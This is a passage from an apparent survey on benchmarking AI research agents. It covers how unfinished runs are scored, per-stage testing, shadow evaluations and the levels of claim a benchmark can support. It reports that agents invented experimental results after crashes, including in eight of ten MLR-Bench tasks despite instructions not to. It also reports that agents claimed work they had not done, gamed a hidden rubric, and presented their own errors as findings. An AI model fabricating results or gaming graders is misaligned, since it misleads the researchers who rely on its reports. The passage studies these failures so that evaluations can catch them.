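| Backbone model | Name, version, provider and settings of every model a system calls |
| Tools and software | Search tools, cut-off date, installed packages and network access |
| Hardware | Processors and memory for each system |
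| Budget | Limits on time, tokens and money, and how much each system used |
| Attempts | Number per task, and who chose the one that counted |
| Human help | What people told the system, and when |
| Changes to the output | Any editing, merging or conversion before grading |
| Judge | Model or people, instructions, and whether the same judge graded every system |
| Failures | Number and cause for each system, and how they affect the average |
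| Origin of each score | New run or copied result, with the source |

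## How should a system that cannot finish be scored?

Even when all systems get equal inputs, some runs end without a result that a judge can score. In one test, AI Scientist v1 turned 51 ideas into 38 papers, as Luo notes, and its average review score of 3.82 leaves out the 13 ideas that never became papers. How experimenters count such failures can change which system comes first.

### Five treatments of unfinished work

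| Treatment | What it measures | Which systems it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the system | How the remaining systems compare | Those that remain |
| Give failed runs zero | What a user can expect from one run | Those that always hand something in, even if it is worthless |
| Average only valid runs | How good the work is when the system finishes | Those that fail on the hardest tasks |
| Compare at the last stage that all systems reach | Ability up to that stage | Those that are weak at later stages |
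| Supply the missing earlier output and test each stage separately | Ability at one stage, given a particular input | Those that make mistakes early |

The second and third treatments are closely related. Suppose a system finishes a share $c$ of its runs, the finished runs average $q$, and each failed run counts as $f$. The overall average is

$$\bar{s} = cq + (1-c)f.$$

Scoring failed runs as zero sets $f = 0$. Leaving them out is equivalent to setting $f = q$, which assumes each failed run would have been as good as the average finished one. That is usually too generous, because runs fail more often on hard tasks.

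Scoring an unfinished run as zero can be too harsh, because a system that completes every experiment and crashes while writing the paper gets the same score as one that never started. One task in *HEPTABench* (2026), a benchmark for high-energy physics, gives credit for each scientific stage independently, but gives no scientific credit unless the system submits a properly formed answer file and a table of results. If the system submits both, a wrong final result doesn't cancel the credit for correctly calculating a particle's lifetime.

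Systems can be compared at the last stage they all complete, if there is one. ARC-Bench compares systems this way, so it can include AIDE-ML, which writes no papers. Adding CycleResearcher, which runs no experiments, would leave no stage that all the systems complete.

### MLR-Bench: a separate test for each stage

A benchmark can avoid this problem by supplying the missing input. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) divides research into four stages (idea, proposal, experiments and paper) and tests systems on each stage separately as well as in full runs. Its 201 topics come from workshops held over three years at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

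| Stage | What the system receives | Tasks | Systems tested | Overall score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Workshop description | 201 | 6 models | 7.68 to 8.11 |
| Proposal | Description and an idea | 201 | 6 models | 7.50 to 8.17 |
| Experiments | Description, idea and proposal | 10 | Claude Code | 7.0 or less from each judge |
| Paper | Report, figures and log from the experiments | 10 | 3 models | 5.90 to 6.60 |
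| Full run | Workshop description | 10 | 3 models | 3.75 to 4.70 |

For the proposal stage, Chen and colleagues randomly picked one of the six models' ideas for each workshop and gave it to every model, so a model that had produced poor ideas could still do well at writing proposals. They used the same method for the later stages, except that they chose the ten sets of inputs for the experiments by hand to keep the work manageable.

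The full runs therefore cover a small part of the benchmark. All ten topics come from ICLR 2025 workshops, and seven are in trustworthy AI, one of the benchmark's nine categories. All ten also looked suitable for a coding agent, so a random sample might have been harder.

Scores on the separate stages predicted scores on full runs poorly. Among the three models that did full runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest scores for ideas and proposals but the highest for the complete paper, 4.70. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for writing but the lowest for full runs, 3.75. These reversals are weak evidence, because the gaps are small, there were only ten tasks, and both models also served as the judges. All the full runs used Claude Code for the experiments, so they compare the models only on the other stages.

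The drop from about 6.3 for writing to about 4.1 for full runs is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't only reflect accumulated errors, because the two scores use different rubrics. The writing rubric covers whether the paper is clear, complete and consistent with the experiments, so a model can score well by writing a clear paper about a bad experiment. The full-run rubric also covers whether the research is new and significant.

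### Results without experiments

The experiments were the weakest part. In eight of the ten tasks, Claude Code based its reported results on synthetic or placeholder data instead of running the planned experiment. In one case, the execution logs show that the agent failed to run the experiment, then wrote code to simulate plausible results. Chen and colleagues found that it did this even when they had told it not to fabricate results.

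Human reviewers caught some cases from the paper alone. One noticed that random sampling scored 0.65 when it should have been close to 0.5. The model judges, which could also read the code and logs, found more cases.

With ten tasks, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The observed rate also comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer agents may do this less often. But the problem persists, as the mismatches between papers and files in ResearchArena's 2026 test show.

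These eight runs are valid if a run only needs to produce a complete set of files, but at most two of the ten are valid if it needs results from a real experiment. A completion rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenters state what counts as complete and who checked it.

This also affects how to score a system that stops instead of inventing results. AutoResearchClaw does not write a paper if its experiments have produced no usable measurements. If failed runs score zero, it gets no credit for stopping, while the full runs in MLR-Bench averaged about 4 out of 10 even though the same coding agent ran their experiments. Like ARC-Bench's timeout rule, scoring failed runs as zero can give invented results a higher score than an honest failure.

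Liu and colleagues show a similar effect when they switched off AutoResearchClaw's check on reported numbers. The number of papers with an acceptable quality score rose from three to five out of ten. People who inspected those five found that three contained values that appeared in no measurement record. The number of acceptable papers with real results fell from three to two.

Besides penalising invented results, a benchmark can give partial credit for stages that a judge has verified. A system with working code and an accurate report of a crash would then score higher than one that submits nothing.

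### What separate stages miss

Separate tests miss the errors that a system carries forward from its own earlier work. Suppose a system writes a sound experiment plan 60% of the time. With a sound plan its experiments succeed 70% of the time, and with a flawed one 20%. Its success rate when it has to use its own plans is

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.50.$$

A test that supplies sound plans would give a score of 70%. Multiplying the two stage scores, 0.6 for planning and 0.7 for experiments, gives 42%, which is also wrong because some experiments succeed despite a flawed plan. Only connected runs, in which each stage uses the system's own output from the previous one, can show how much its mistakes lower its success rate.

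The quality of the supplied input therefore matters. ResearchFlow-Eval's separate tests start from good work based on a published paper, while MLR-Bench supplies outputs from other AI systems, which can be bad. Chen and colleagues suggest that weak experimental results lowered the writing scores. If so, the writing test partly measures the quality of Claude Code's experiments. The ranking of the three writers is still fair because they all received the same material.

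Fixed inputs also prevent a system from returning to an earlier stage. If the experiment stage were tested separately, AutoResearchClaw would have to keep the supplied proposal even after an experiment failed. A system that chooses modest ideas to match what it can implement would also lose that advantage if someone else supplied the idea.

Judges can make a related mistake when they score one stage before anyone has tried the next. Based only on the text, they gave the six models' ideas between 6.65 and 7.11 out of 10 for feasibility, but Claude Code failed to carry out most of the experiments it received.

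Separate tests are most useful for finding out why a full run failed. If a system does badly on the whole pipeline but runs experiments well when given a good plan, its developers should work on planning. Separate tests are less useful for predicting what a user will get from the whole system.

### Seven levels of human help

ARC-Bench's test of human help shows how much a ranking can change depending on how failures are handled. Liu and colleagues ran AutoResearchClaw once on each of ten topics under each of seven schedules of scripted guidance. Only runs that produced a valid paper had a quality score, from 1 to 10. The first two numeric columns below are theirs, and the rest are calculated from their figures.

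| When the system got help | Valid papers | Average of valid papers | Average with failures at 0 | Average with failures at 1 | Papers scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six key decisions ("CoPilot") | 8 | 7.27 | 5.82 | 6.02 | 7 |
| Every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5.19 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Only after the experiments | 6 | 5.08 | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3 |
| Three checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5.03 | 5.03 | 5 |
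| Between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3.40 | 3.70 | 3 |
| Only before the experiments | 8 | 4.28 | 3.42 | 3.62 | 3 |
| Never | 8 | 4.03 | 3.22 | 3.42 | 2 |

Help after the experiments ranks third if only valid papers count. With the four failures at zero, its average is

$$\frac{6 \times 5.08 + 4 \times 0}{10} = 3.05,$$

which is the lowest of the seven. The valid papers were fairly good, but guidance at that point can't supply measurements that the experiments failed to produce.

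Even last place depends on how a failure is scored. The quality scale starts at 1, so scoring a failure as zero treats a missing paper as worse than the worst possible paper. If failures score 1, the system helped after the experiments gets 3.45 and the unguided system comes last with 3.42. Their order reverses if a failure scores below 0.88. But to get back to third place, the system helped after the experiments would need about 4.96 points for each missing paper, nearly its average for finished papers.

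The last column avoids this choice because it counts a missing paper as not good. Liu and colleagues report the share of valid papers that scored at least 5, which is 87.5% for CoPilot and 50% for help after the experiments. As a share of all ten topics, the figures are 70% and 30%.

The differences in completion may be mostly luck. The runs that received help after the experiments got none before stage 14 of 23, so until then they worked the same way as the unguided runs, eight of which produced valid papers. If the true completion rate is 80%, ten runs will produce six or fewer valid papers about 12% of the time. CoPilot also intervened at all three checkpoints in the fourth row, yet it finished two fewer papers. Across the seven schedules, 57 of 70 runs (81%) finished, and at that rate chance could easily produce a spread from six to ten per schedule.

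The order of the bottom four is therefore unreliable. One more paper of average quality would raise the score for help after the experiments from 3.05 to 3.56, moving it from last place to fourth. CoPilot's first place is more secure because it leads under every treatment in the table.

The researchers also compared schedules only on topics where both had produced a valid paper. CoPilot beat no help by 3.21 points and help at every stage by 2.16. Its leads were similar, at 3.24 and 2.08, when each schedule was averaged over all its valid papers, so CoPilot's lead didn't come from failing on hard topics. But comparing only shared topics ignores failures. When failures are scored as zero, CoPilot's lead over help at every stage falls to 0.63.

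### How dropping hard topics flatters a system

Suppose a system finishes all ten topics in a benchmark, and its papers score 6 on each of the six easy topics and 3 on each of the four hard ones. Its average is 4.8. A worse system writes equally good papers on the easy topics but crashes on every hard one. If only valid runs count, the worse system averages 6.0 and scores higher because its crashes removed the hard topics from its average.

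Something like this happened when Liu and colleagues tested versions of AutoResearchClaw with parts removed, keeping the best of three papers on each of the ten topics. One version had no debate between agents, and another couldn't repair failed experiments.

| Version | Topics finished | Average of finished topics | Average with failures at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
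| No debate | 10 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| No repair | 6 | 4.83 | 2.90 |
| Neither | 4 | 3.47 | 1.39 |

Debate matters more when only finished topics are scored. Removing it lowers the average by 1.37 points, while removing repair lowers it by 0.79. When failures count as zero, removing repair lowers the average by 2.72 points, twice as much as removing debate. The researchers call debate the largest contributor to quality and repair the largest contributor to completion, and note that the topics finished without repair were disproportionately easy. The 0.79 figure therefore probably understates how much repair improves quality, because the complete system's average includes the four harder topics that went unfinished without repair.

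A fairer estimate would compare both versions on the six topics that the weaker one finished, and report separately that it failed on the other four. This requires the score for each topic, which a table of averages doesn't provide.

### Twenty science tasks and the missing software

Failures are hardest to interpret when systems didn't have the same software. Liu and colleagues tested systems on ARC-Bench's extension to other sciences, using ten tasks in high-energy physics, seven in biology and three in statistics. (The release, *ARC Bench*, adds ten on quantum computing.) The physics tasks need specialised programs such as MadGraph, which simulates particle collisions, and the biology tasks need COBRApy, which models metabolism. AIDE-ML and AI Scientist v2 failed to install this software and got zero on all 17 physics and biology tasks. AutoResearchClaw passed the work to specialised agents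 whose software its developers had already installed.

| System | Biology | Statistics | Physics | Published overall score | Recalculated for 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw, guided | 0.912 | 0.898 | 0.489 | 0.867 | 0.698 |
| AIDE-ML | Failed | 0.452 | Failed | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| AI Scientist v2 | Failed | 0.418 | Failed | 0.084 | 0.063 |

Zero is the right score if installing software counts as part of research. A scientist who can't get the simulation program running has no result, and someone who wants to use AI Scientist v2 for particle physics will face the same problem. But AutoResearchClaw's developers installed the software in advance, so its agents didn't have to do it during the task either, and the comparison doesn't show that AutoResearchClaw is better at installing software.

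The other reading is that the inputs were unequal, because fair inputs include software, and that the zeros show only what each system's environment contained. Liu and colleagues partly accept this, since they attribute the zeros to missing scientific software, but they also call the conditions "fair-input".

The second reading fits the experiment better, because software wasn't the only difference. AutoResearchClaw's specialised agents also had ready-made skills for these programs and ran inside Claude Code, and the table gives results only for its guided version. Its competitors had none of this. The result is still useful for comparing finished products, since it shows that AutoResearchClaw comes equipped for these fields and the others don't, but it is poor evidence that AutoResearchClaw's research design is better.

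Two more runs would distinguish between the explanations, one with the software already installed for every system and one in which every system has to install it. *HEPTABench* makes the first test easier by publishing its physics tools as a numbered release that anyone can give to any system.

The statistics tasks come closest to an equal comparison because they need no special software. AutoResearchClaw scored about twice as high as the others on them, but there are only three tasks, and its average covers two. Its third run finished without the required metric files, and the researchers left it out. Counting that run as zero would lower the average from 0.898 to 0.599, and AutoResearchClaw would still lead, but by much less. The researchers did count the competitors' failures in physics and biology as zero in the overall score.

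The published overall score for AutoResearchClaw doesn't match the stated number of tasks. According to the paper, it is an average over all 20 tasks, which would be

$$\frac{7 \times 0.912 + 3 \times 0.898 + 10 \times 0.489}{20} = 0.698,$$

or 0.654 with the third statistics run at zero. The published 0.867 is too high in either case. The scores for the other two systems are also too high, by about a third.

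All three published numbers do fit a set of ten runs, with seven in biology, two in statistics and one in physics:

$$\frac{7 \times 0.912 + 2 \times 0.898 + 1 \times 0.489}{10} = 0.867.$$

The same weights give 0.090 for AIDE-ML and 0.084 for AI Scientist v2. The overall scores may therefore date from when the researchers had run only one physics task. The paper also mentions only one published curve when describing the physics results, although each of the ten tasks has its own reference figure. If the physics score comes from a single task, the mistake is in the stated coverage instead, and the results are missing nine physics tasks.

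The correction hardly changes the comparison between systems, because AutoResearchClaw scores about ten times as high as AIDE-ML with either set of weights. It matters more for judging how good AutoResearchClaw is at science in general. The system earned less than half of the marks in physics, the largest of the three fields, yet an overall score of 0.87 suggests that it does well almost everywhere.

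### The exclusion of Agent Laboratory

Liu and colleagues left Agent Laboratory out of their comparison because, they say, it doesn't run end to end under fair-input conditions. This could well be true, since ARC-Bench's topics might not include the kind of detailed notes Agent Laboratory had in MLReplicate.

However, the stated reason for excluding Agent Laboratory doesn't fit the main comparison well. That comparison doesn't require a paper, and it includes AIDE-ML, which can't produce one. A requirement to go from idea to paper would have excluded AIDE-ML too. If systems only had to run experiments, Agent Laboratory should have been tested, since the researchers' own feature table lists it as partially supporting real experiments.

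Excluding a system also hides information that a low score would provide. A reader can't tell whether Agent Laboratory failed on all 25 topics, failed on a few in a trial, or never ran. It may even have avoided a bad result by being excluded. A row showing how many topics it finished and why it failed on the others would have shown what happened.

It is reasonable to exclude a system that has no way to attempt the task, such as CycleResearcher in a test of experiments. For less clear cases, experimenters can set an entry rule before they see any results, such as one scorable submission in three trial topics. They should then publish the trials of any system that fails the rule.

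### Which failures should count

A run can fail for reasons unrelated to the system being tested. Luo ran XScientist and AI Scientist v2 on the same ten ScienceAgentBench tasks, and they solved two and one respectively. But six of each system's ten runs failed because of problems at the language model provider. The success rates are 20% and 10% over all runs, or 50% and 25% over the four submissions from each system, and neither comparison shows which system is better.

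Low scores can also result from problems with the task. In another of Luo's tests, both systems got zero on a CORE-Bench task because its script relied on a function that Python 3.13 no longer has. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) reports a similar problem with partial scores. When a system couldn't reach a language model that the task required, every later rubric item that depended on that model also got zero, so one missing resource could look like several research failures.

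The stage at which a run stops may not be the stage that caused the failure. Of the 13 invalid runs in the test of human help, 11 stopped just before AutoResearchClaw was due to draft the paper, when it checks for usable measurements. The problems had arisen earlier, because packages were missing, datasets wouldn't load, or the planned experiment was too large for the time available. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this check groups together failures with very different causes.

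Experimenters can handle each cause differently, as long as they apply the same rule to every system.

| Cause | Example | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Outside service | The model provider returns errors | Repeat the run |
| Faulty task | A supplied script doesn't work with the installed Python | Repair the task and rerun every system, or drop it for all |
| Missing software | MadGraph isn't installed | Count it only if installation is part of the stated task |
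| Poor planning | The experiment needs more time than the limit allows | Count it as a failure |
| Invented results | The system simulates data after a crash | Count it as a failure, even if the files are complete |

A fixed set of labels makes the causes of failure easier to compare. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real requests from scientists, has several such labels, including stopping too early, fabricating results, ignoring supplied files and being cut off. A judge can attach more than one to a run, which helps when a system ignores its data and then makes up a result.

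### What to report

For each system, a benchmark should report:

- the completion rate, with the definition of a valid run;
- the average score over valid runs;
- the average score over all runs, with the value given to a failure;
- the stage where each failed run stopped, and the cause.

The first three numbers are easy to report, and readers need all three. For help after the experiments, they would be 60%, 5.08 and 3.05. Someone who can rerun a failed project may care most about the 5.08, while someone who needs a result by tomorrow should look at the 60% and the 3.05. If a benchmark publishes its results for every topic, readers can also give failures a different score or compare two systems only on the topics that both finished.

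Repeated runs show whether a system fails on particular tasks or at random. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) describes a physics benchmark that runs each model three times on each of 50 cases. It reports the share of cases in which a model reaches a set standard at least once, and the share in which it does so all three times. A system that succeeds 80% of the time on every case, independently, would reach the standard at least once in 99% of cases and all three times in only 51%. A system that always succeeds on 80% of cases and always fails on the rest would get 80% on both measures. Both systems have the same average completion rate, but rerunning a failed project would help only with the first system.

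## Do benchmark scores predict the ability to do real research?

A system that finishes every task in a benchmark may still be of little use to a working scientist. Checking whether it is useful takes evidence from outside the benchmark. Experts can judge the system's work on a question they know well, or the system can attempt research that is still under way. The strongest evidence is that other people use its results, because users have their own reasons to check them.

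Ideally, researchers would score many systems on a benchmark, have the same systems do real research, and see whether the two rankings agree. Most studies instead test a few systems on something close to real research and leave readers to compare the results with benchmark scores.

Conference acceptance is a noisy measure of research quality. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. With that much noise, even a benchmark that measured research quality perfectly would correlate with review scores at only about $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88%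 chance of at least one acceptance.

### Agents and researchers on the same question

In summer 2026 Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, who wrote that paper, tried another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They worked with researchers who had written two papers that were submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. They gave an agent a central question from each paper, and the researchers graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up or remember the findings, because they were neither online nor in its training data.

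One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a tabular model is suited to. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each question it had $3,000 for model calls, GPU credits, web access, and five days, which the researchers extended to six.

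The human authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Data for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and impressed the authors with their review of the literature. Their first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own. They did worse after early tests failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, objected that a few failed signals don't show that every signal would fail.

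An AI reviewer built into the setup never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they had enough time to start again. Both agents left more than half of their model-call budget unspent, and both exceeded the conference's page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors for predictions before sharing any results. The median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would get a "weak accept" or better. If that was right, two rejections in a row would still happen 49% of the time, so the two rejections alone are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. The reasons for the rejections are better evidence because they were similar in both cases. The same reasons also came up when GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the second question in Codex, although that agent spent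 its whole $3,000 in just over two days.

The design has other weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. Nobody tested what a person could do in six days. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is near, which could have affected how they read the logs.

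### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) covers more questions but has no expert graders. It uses 15 unpublished follow-up ideas collected from ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. One idea was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also set the conditions that a good follow-up paper must meet. Agents saw these conditions in advance, so they couldn't lose marks for missing a hidden detail, as they could in ResearchClawBench's battery task.

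Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and GPT-6 Astra judged each paper, along with its code and logs, four times. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later study of the same papers, the judge had to justify every decision and point to its evidence. A paper was valid only if it passed every item on integrity, completeness and scientific success.

| Agent's model | Integrity items passed | Research items passed | Papers passing all integrity items | Valid papers |
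|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 of 15 | 0 |

Reporting only the share of items passed would make the best agent look close to success. The zeros are partly due to strict grading, since 128 of the 135 papers lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan dated before the experiments. A scientist might forgive that, but it is much more serious that 83 papers missed a scientific target and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed.

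These results look much worse for honesty than the shadow evaluations, where the researchers found no misrepresented results in the final papers, but the two teams used different definitions. Lee and colleagues also count any mismatch between a paper and its code as an integrity failure, and they found such mismatches in 90 papers. Their judge, GPT-6 Astra, may also be biased, because it graded its own papers and gave them the highest scores. The scientists wrote and checked the criteria but didn't grade the papers.

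### Five levels of claim

Zhang and colleagues' survey sorts benchmarks by the strongest claim that each benchmark's main design can support. Its literature search ended in May 2026. Entries marked with an asterisk cover later work, classified using the survey's definitions.

| Level | What a good result supports | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface plausibility | The output looks like research | ResearchArena's review of manuscripts alone* | The reviewer sees no code or logs |
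| 2. Task correctness | The output passes stated checks | MLE-bench, ASI-Bench*, ResearchClawBench* | The developers compare results with hidden labels, a reference result or a published paper |
| 3. Process-grounded competence | The system did the work in a sound way | BLADE, MLR-Bench, AstaBench's end-to-end tasks, Into the Unknown* | The judge checks analysis choices or research steps |
| 4. Human- or utility-calibrated performance | The result relates to what people can do, prefer or use | RE-Bench, shadow evaluations* | Experts attempt the same tasks or grade the work |
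| 5. Scientific contribution | The field has learned something new | None yet | This needs novelty, sound methods and validation by the standards of the field |

The levels describe evidence, not the difficulty of the research. RE-Bench is at level 4 because 61 experts made 71 attempts at its tasks, but those tasks are seven engineering problems with a fixed metric. MLR-Bench covers the whole path from idea to paper but is only at level 3. MLE-bench also compares systems with humans, through its medals, but this comparison is too loose for level 4 because the benchmark uses re-split test data.

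Most benchmarks in the survey are at level 2. Their scores can be accurate without showing whether a system would choose a sensible method or notice that its result is meaningless. Zhang and colleagues warn that nobody has validated the levels as a measurement scale, so averaging them or treating them as equally spaced would be a mistake.

### ASI-Bench: the same task with less help

Benchmarks also differ in how much of the research is already done in the instructions. In August 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured this directly in *ASI-BENCH*. They started with more than 1,300 candidate ideas and built 60 tasks in 11 fields, from mathematics to medicine. Each task has four versions of the instructions, all with the same data, required files and scoring.

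In one task, an agent receives recordings of a pattern that changes over time in two dimensions and has to predict its future state. The first version gives the full equation. In its linear part, a wave with wave numbers $k_x$ and $k_y$ grows or shrinks at the rate

$$L(k_x,k_y) = -\alpha + k_x^2 + \mu k_y^2 - \nu k_x^4 - 2\gamma k_x^2 k_y^2 - \delta k_y^4,$$

where the Greek letters are constants that the agent receives. Long waves can grow, but the fourth powers make short waves die out extremely fast, so an ordinary solver needs tiny time steps to stay stable. The instructions therefore also specify a suitable solver, step by step.

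The second version describes only the type of equation and some families of solvers. The third gives just the goal and the data. The fourth adds distractions, including chatter about sports and notes that suggest the wrong equation. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Instructions | All 18 configurations | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) | Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.9 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
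| Type of method | 29.1 | 49.6 | 45.8 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 | 40.7 |
| Goal and data, with distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 | 42.4 |

With full instructions, the two leading agents are level, but without them GPT-5.6 Sol is 11 points ahead. A benchmark with detailed instructions would have missed this difference. However, the figures for Claude Opus 5 come from a single run, while the others come from three.

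Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure, because scores fall by 22 points when the detailed steps are removed and by only 2.5 more when the method is removed too. But part of the 22-point drop may come from having to find the right scientific model, since the first version of the pattern example includes the exact equation, which the agent has to work out in the second.

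Even the third version falls short of open research, because every task has a reference result that a program can reproduce, and someone has already chosen the question and the data to answer it.

### Reasons to discount a high score

Benchmark tasks are short. ASI-Bench agents took an average of 38 minutes per task with full instructions and about 46 minutes when given only the goal and the data. The agents in the shadow evaluations had six days, and their worst mistakes were in deciding when to abandon a research direction. That decision hardly arises in a task that takes less than an hour.

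Partial credit can also make unusable work look nearly finished. The research institute Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own staff's work, including planning research projects and running a pilot experiment (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria. Yet Epoch would have rejected every one of those tasks or sent it back for revision if it had come from an employee. The unmet criteria tended to cover the harder parts of the work, such as turning a promising idea into an experiment someone could run.

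Developers may also tune systems to the rubric. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, June 2026) showed that agents can do this themselves. An agent submitted instructions for producing text, received scores from a judge with a hidden rubric, and revised the instructions. Frontier models generally scored higher when they could consult the judge more often. A developer who repeatedly tests an AI scientist against the same judge could raise its scores in the same way, whether or not the research improves.

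Benchmarks can also be faulty. In October 2026, Epoch published verdicts on eight benchmarks. It verified one, called three flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four.

### Reasons to discount a low score

Published scores age quickly. Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 in the shadow evaluations. They could not test Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited it in AI research. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents a newer benchmark of 45 tasks in AI development, such as choosing training data. In results published on 2 December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7%, up from 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out about a month earlier.

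Like MLRC-Bench, RSI Bench scores the baseline as 0, but 100 stands for a perfect result instead of the best human one. A perfect result may be impossible, so a score of 29.7% doesn't mean that the model is 30% as good as a human researcher. No system averaged more than 6.2% on training a model from scratch, which could be due to weak agents, a strong baseline or the limited computing time of at most 12 hours on an H100 processor.

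Budgets do affect scores in some tests. When given only the goal and data on ASI-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.6 at its highest reasoning setting, up from 40.9 at a lower one. But more time helps only if an agent uses it well. Lee and colleagues set no time limit and restarted agents that stopped early, but found no sign that an agent did better on the papers where it ran longer.

Rubrics based on a published paper can lower scores too, since they may penalise a valid alternative to the paper's approach. This can't explain why papers were rejected in the shadow evaluations, where the graders objected to the choice of data and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

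The newest results mostly agree that agents don't yet meet the standard their testers set:

| Test | Date of results | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ASI-Bench, goal and data only | August 2026 | 51.6 of 100 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Into the Unknown | October 2026 | No valid paper among 135 |
| Epoch's own work | October 2026 | 65% of criteria (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierML, 25 machine-learning challenges | November 2026 | All five models below target |
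| RSI Bench | December 2026 | 29.7% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The FrontierML result comes from Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). Epoch later repeated its test with six newer models, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, so leading on benchmarks did not make a model good enough for this work. Owen, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), also concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from another Epoch test.

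### What AI systems have achieved outside benchmarks

Some real achievements are much more impressive than these scores suggest. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central problems in every dimension: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades, so the result meets the standard of level 5.

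Results in AI research are more mixed. In 2025 the main ACL conference on language processing accepted a paper produced by a system called Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Agents have also beaten human experts at making a small language model train faster. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution, so it is hard for outsiders to judge.

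A system can also be useful long before it can work alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. The researchers randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot compares two models on a single task, so it can't show how much faster either makes research in general. But unlike autonomous benchmarks, it measures how well a model helps a person, who can discard its bad ideas and keep the good ones.

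### Why a proof is easier to check than an experiment

Mathematicians and experimental researchers check results differently. A small, trusted program can check each step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, and it was in Lean a day later. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

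A program can't check an experimental claim in this way. It can rerun the code and compare the numbers, but it can't establish that the data are sound, that the control was adequate or that the result will hold elsewhere. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for an experiment so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A rerun would have reproduced the failures, but the conclusion was wrong.

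Reliable checking also makes repeated attempts much more valuable. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993,$$

and the checker will pick it out from the failures. Now suppose the system runs 500 experiments on effects that don't exist. About 25 will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and nothing in those results marks them as false. More attempts bring a mathematician closer to a proof, but they can leave an experimenter with more false findings to rule out.

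Benchmarks do seem to reflect strength in mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record on Epoch's mathematics index. But the famous conjectures also came with a precise question and a clear standard of success, which people had supplied long before. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing answer, and they failed to do so.
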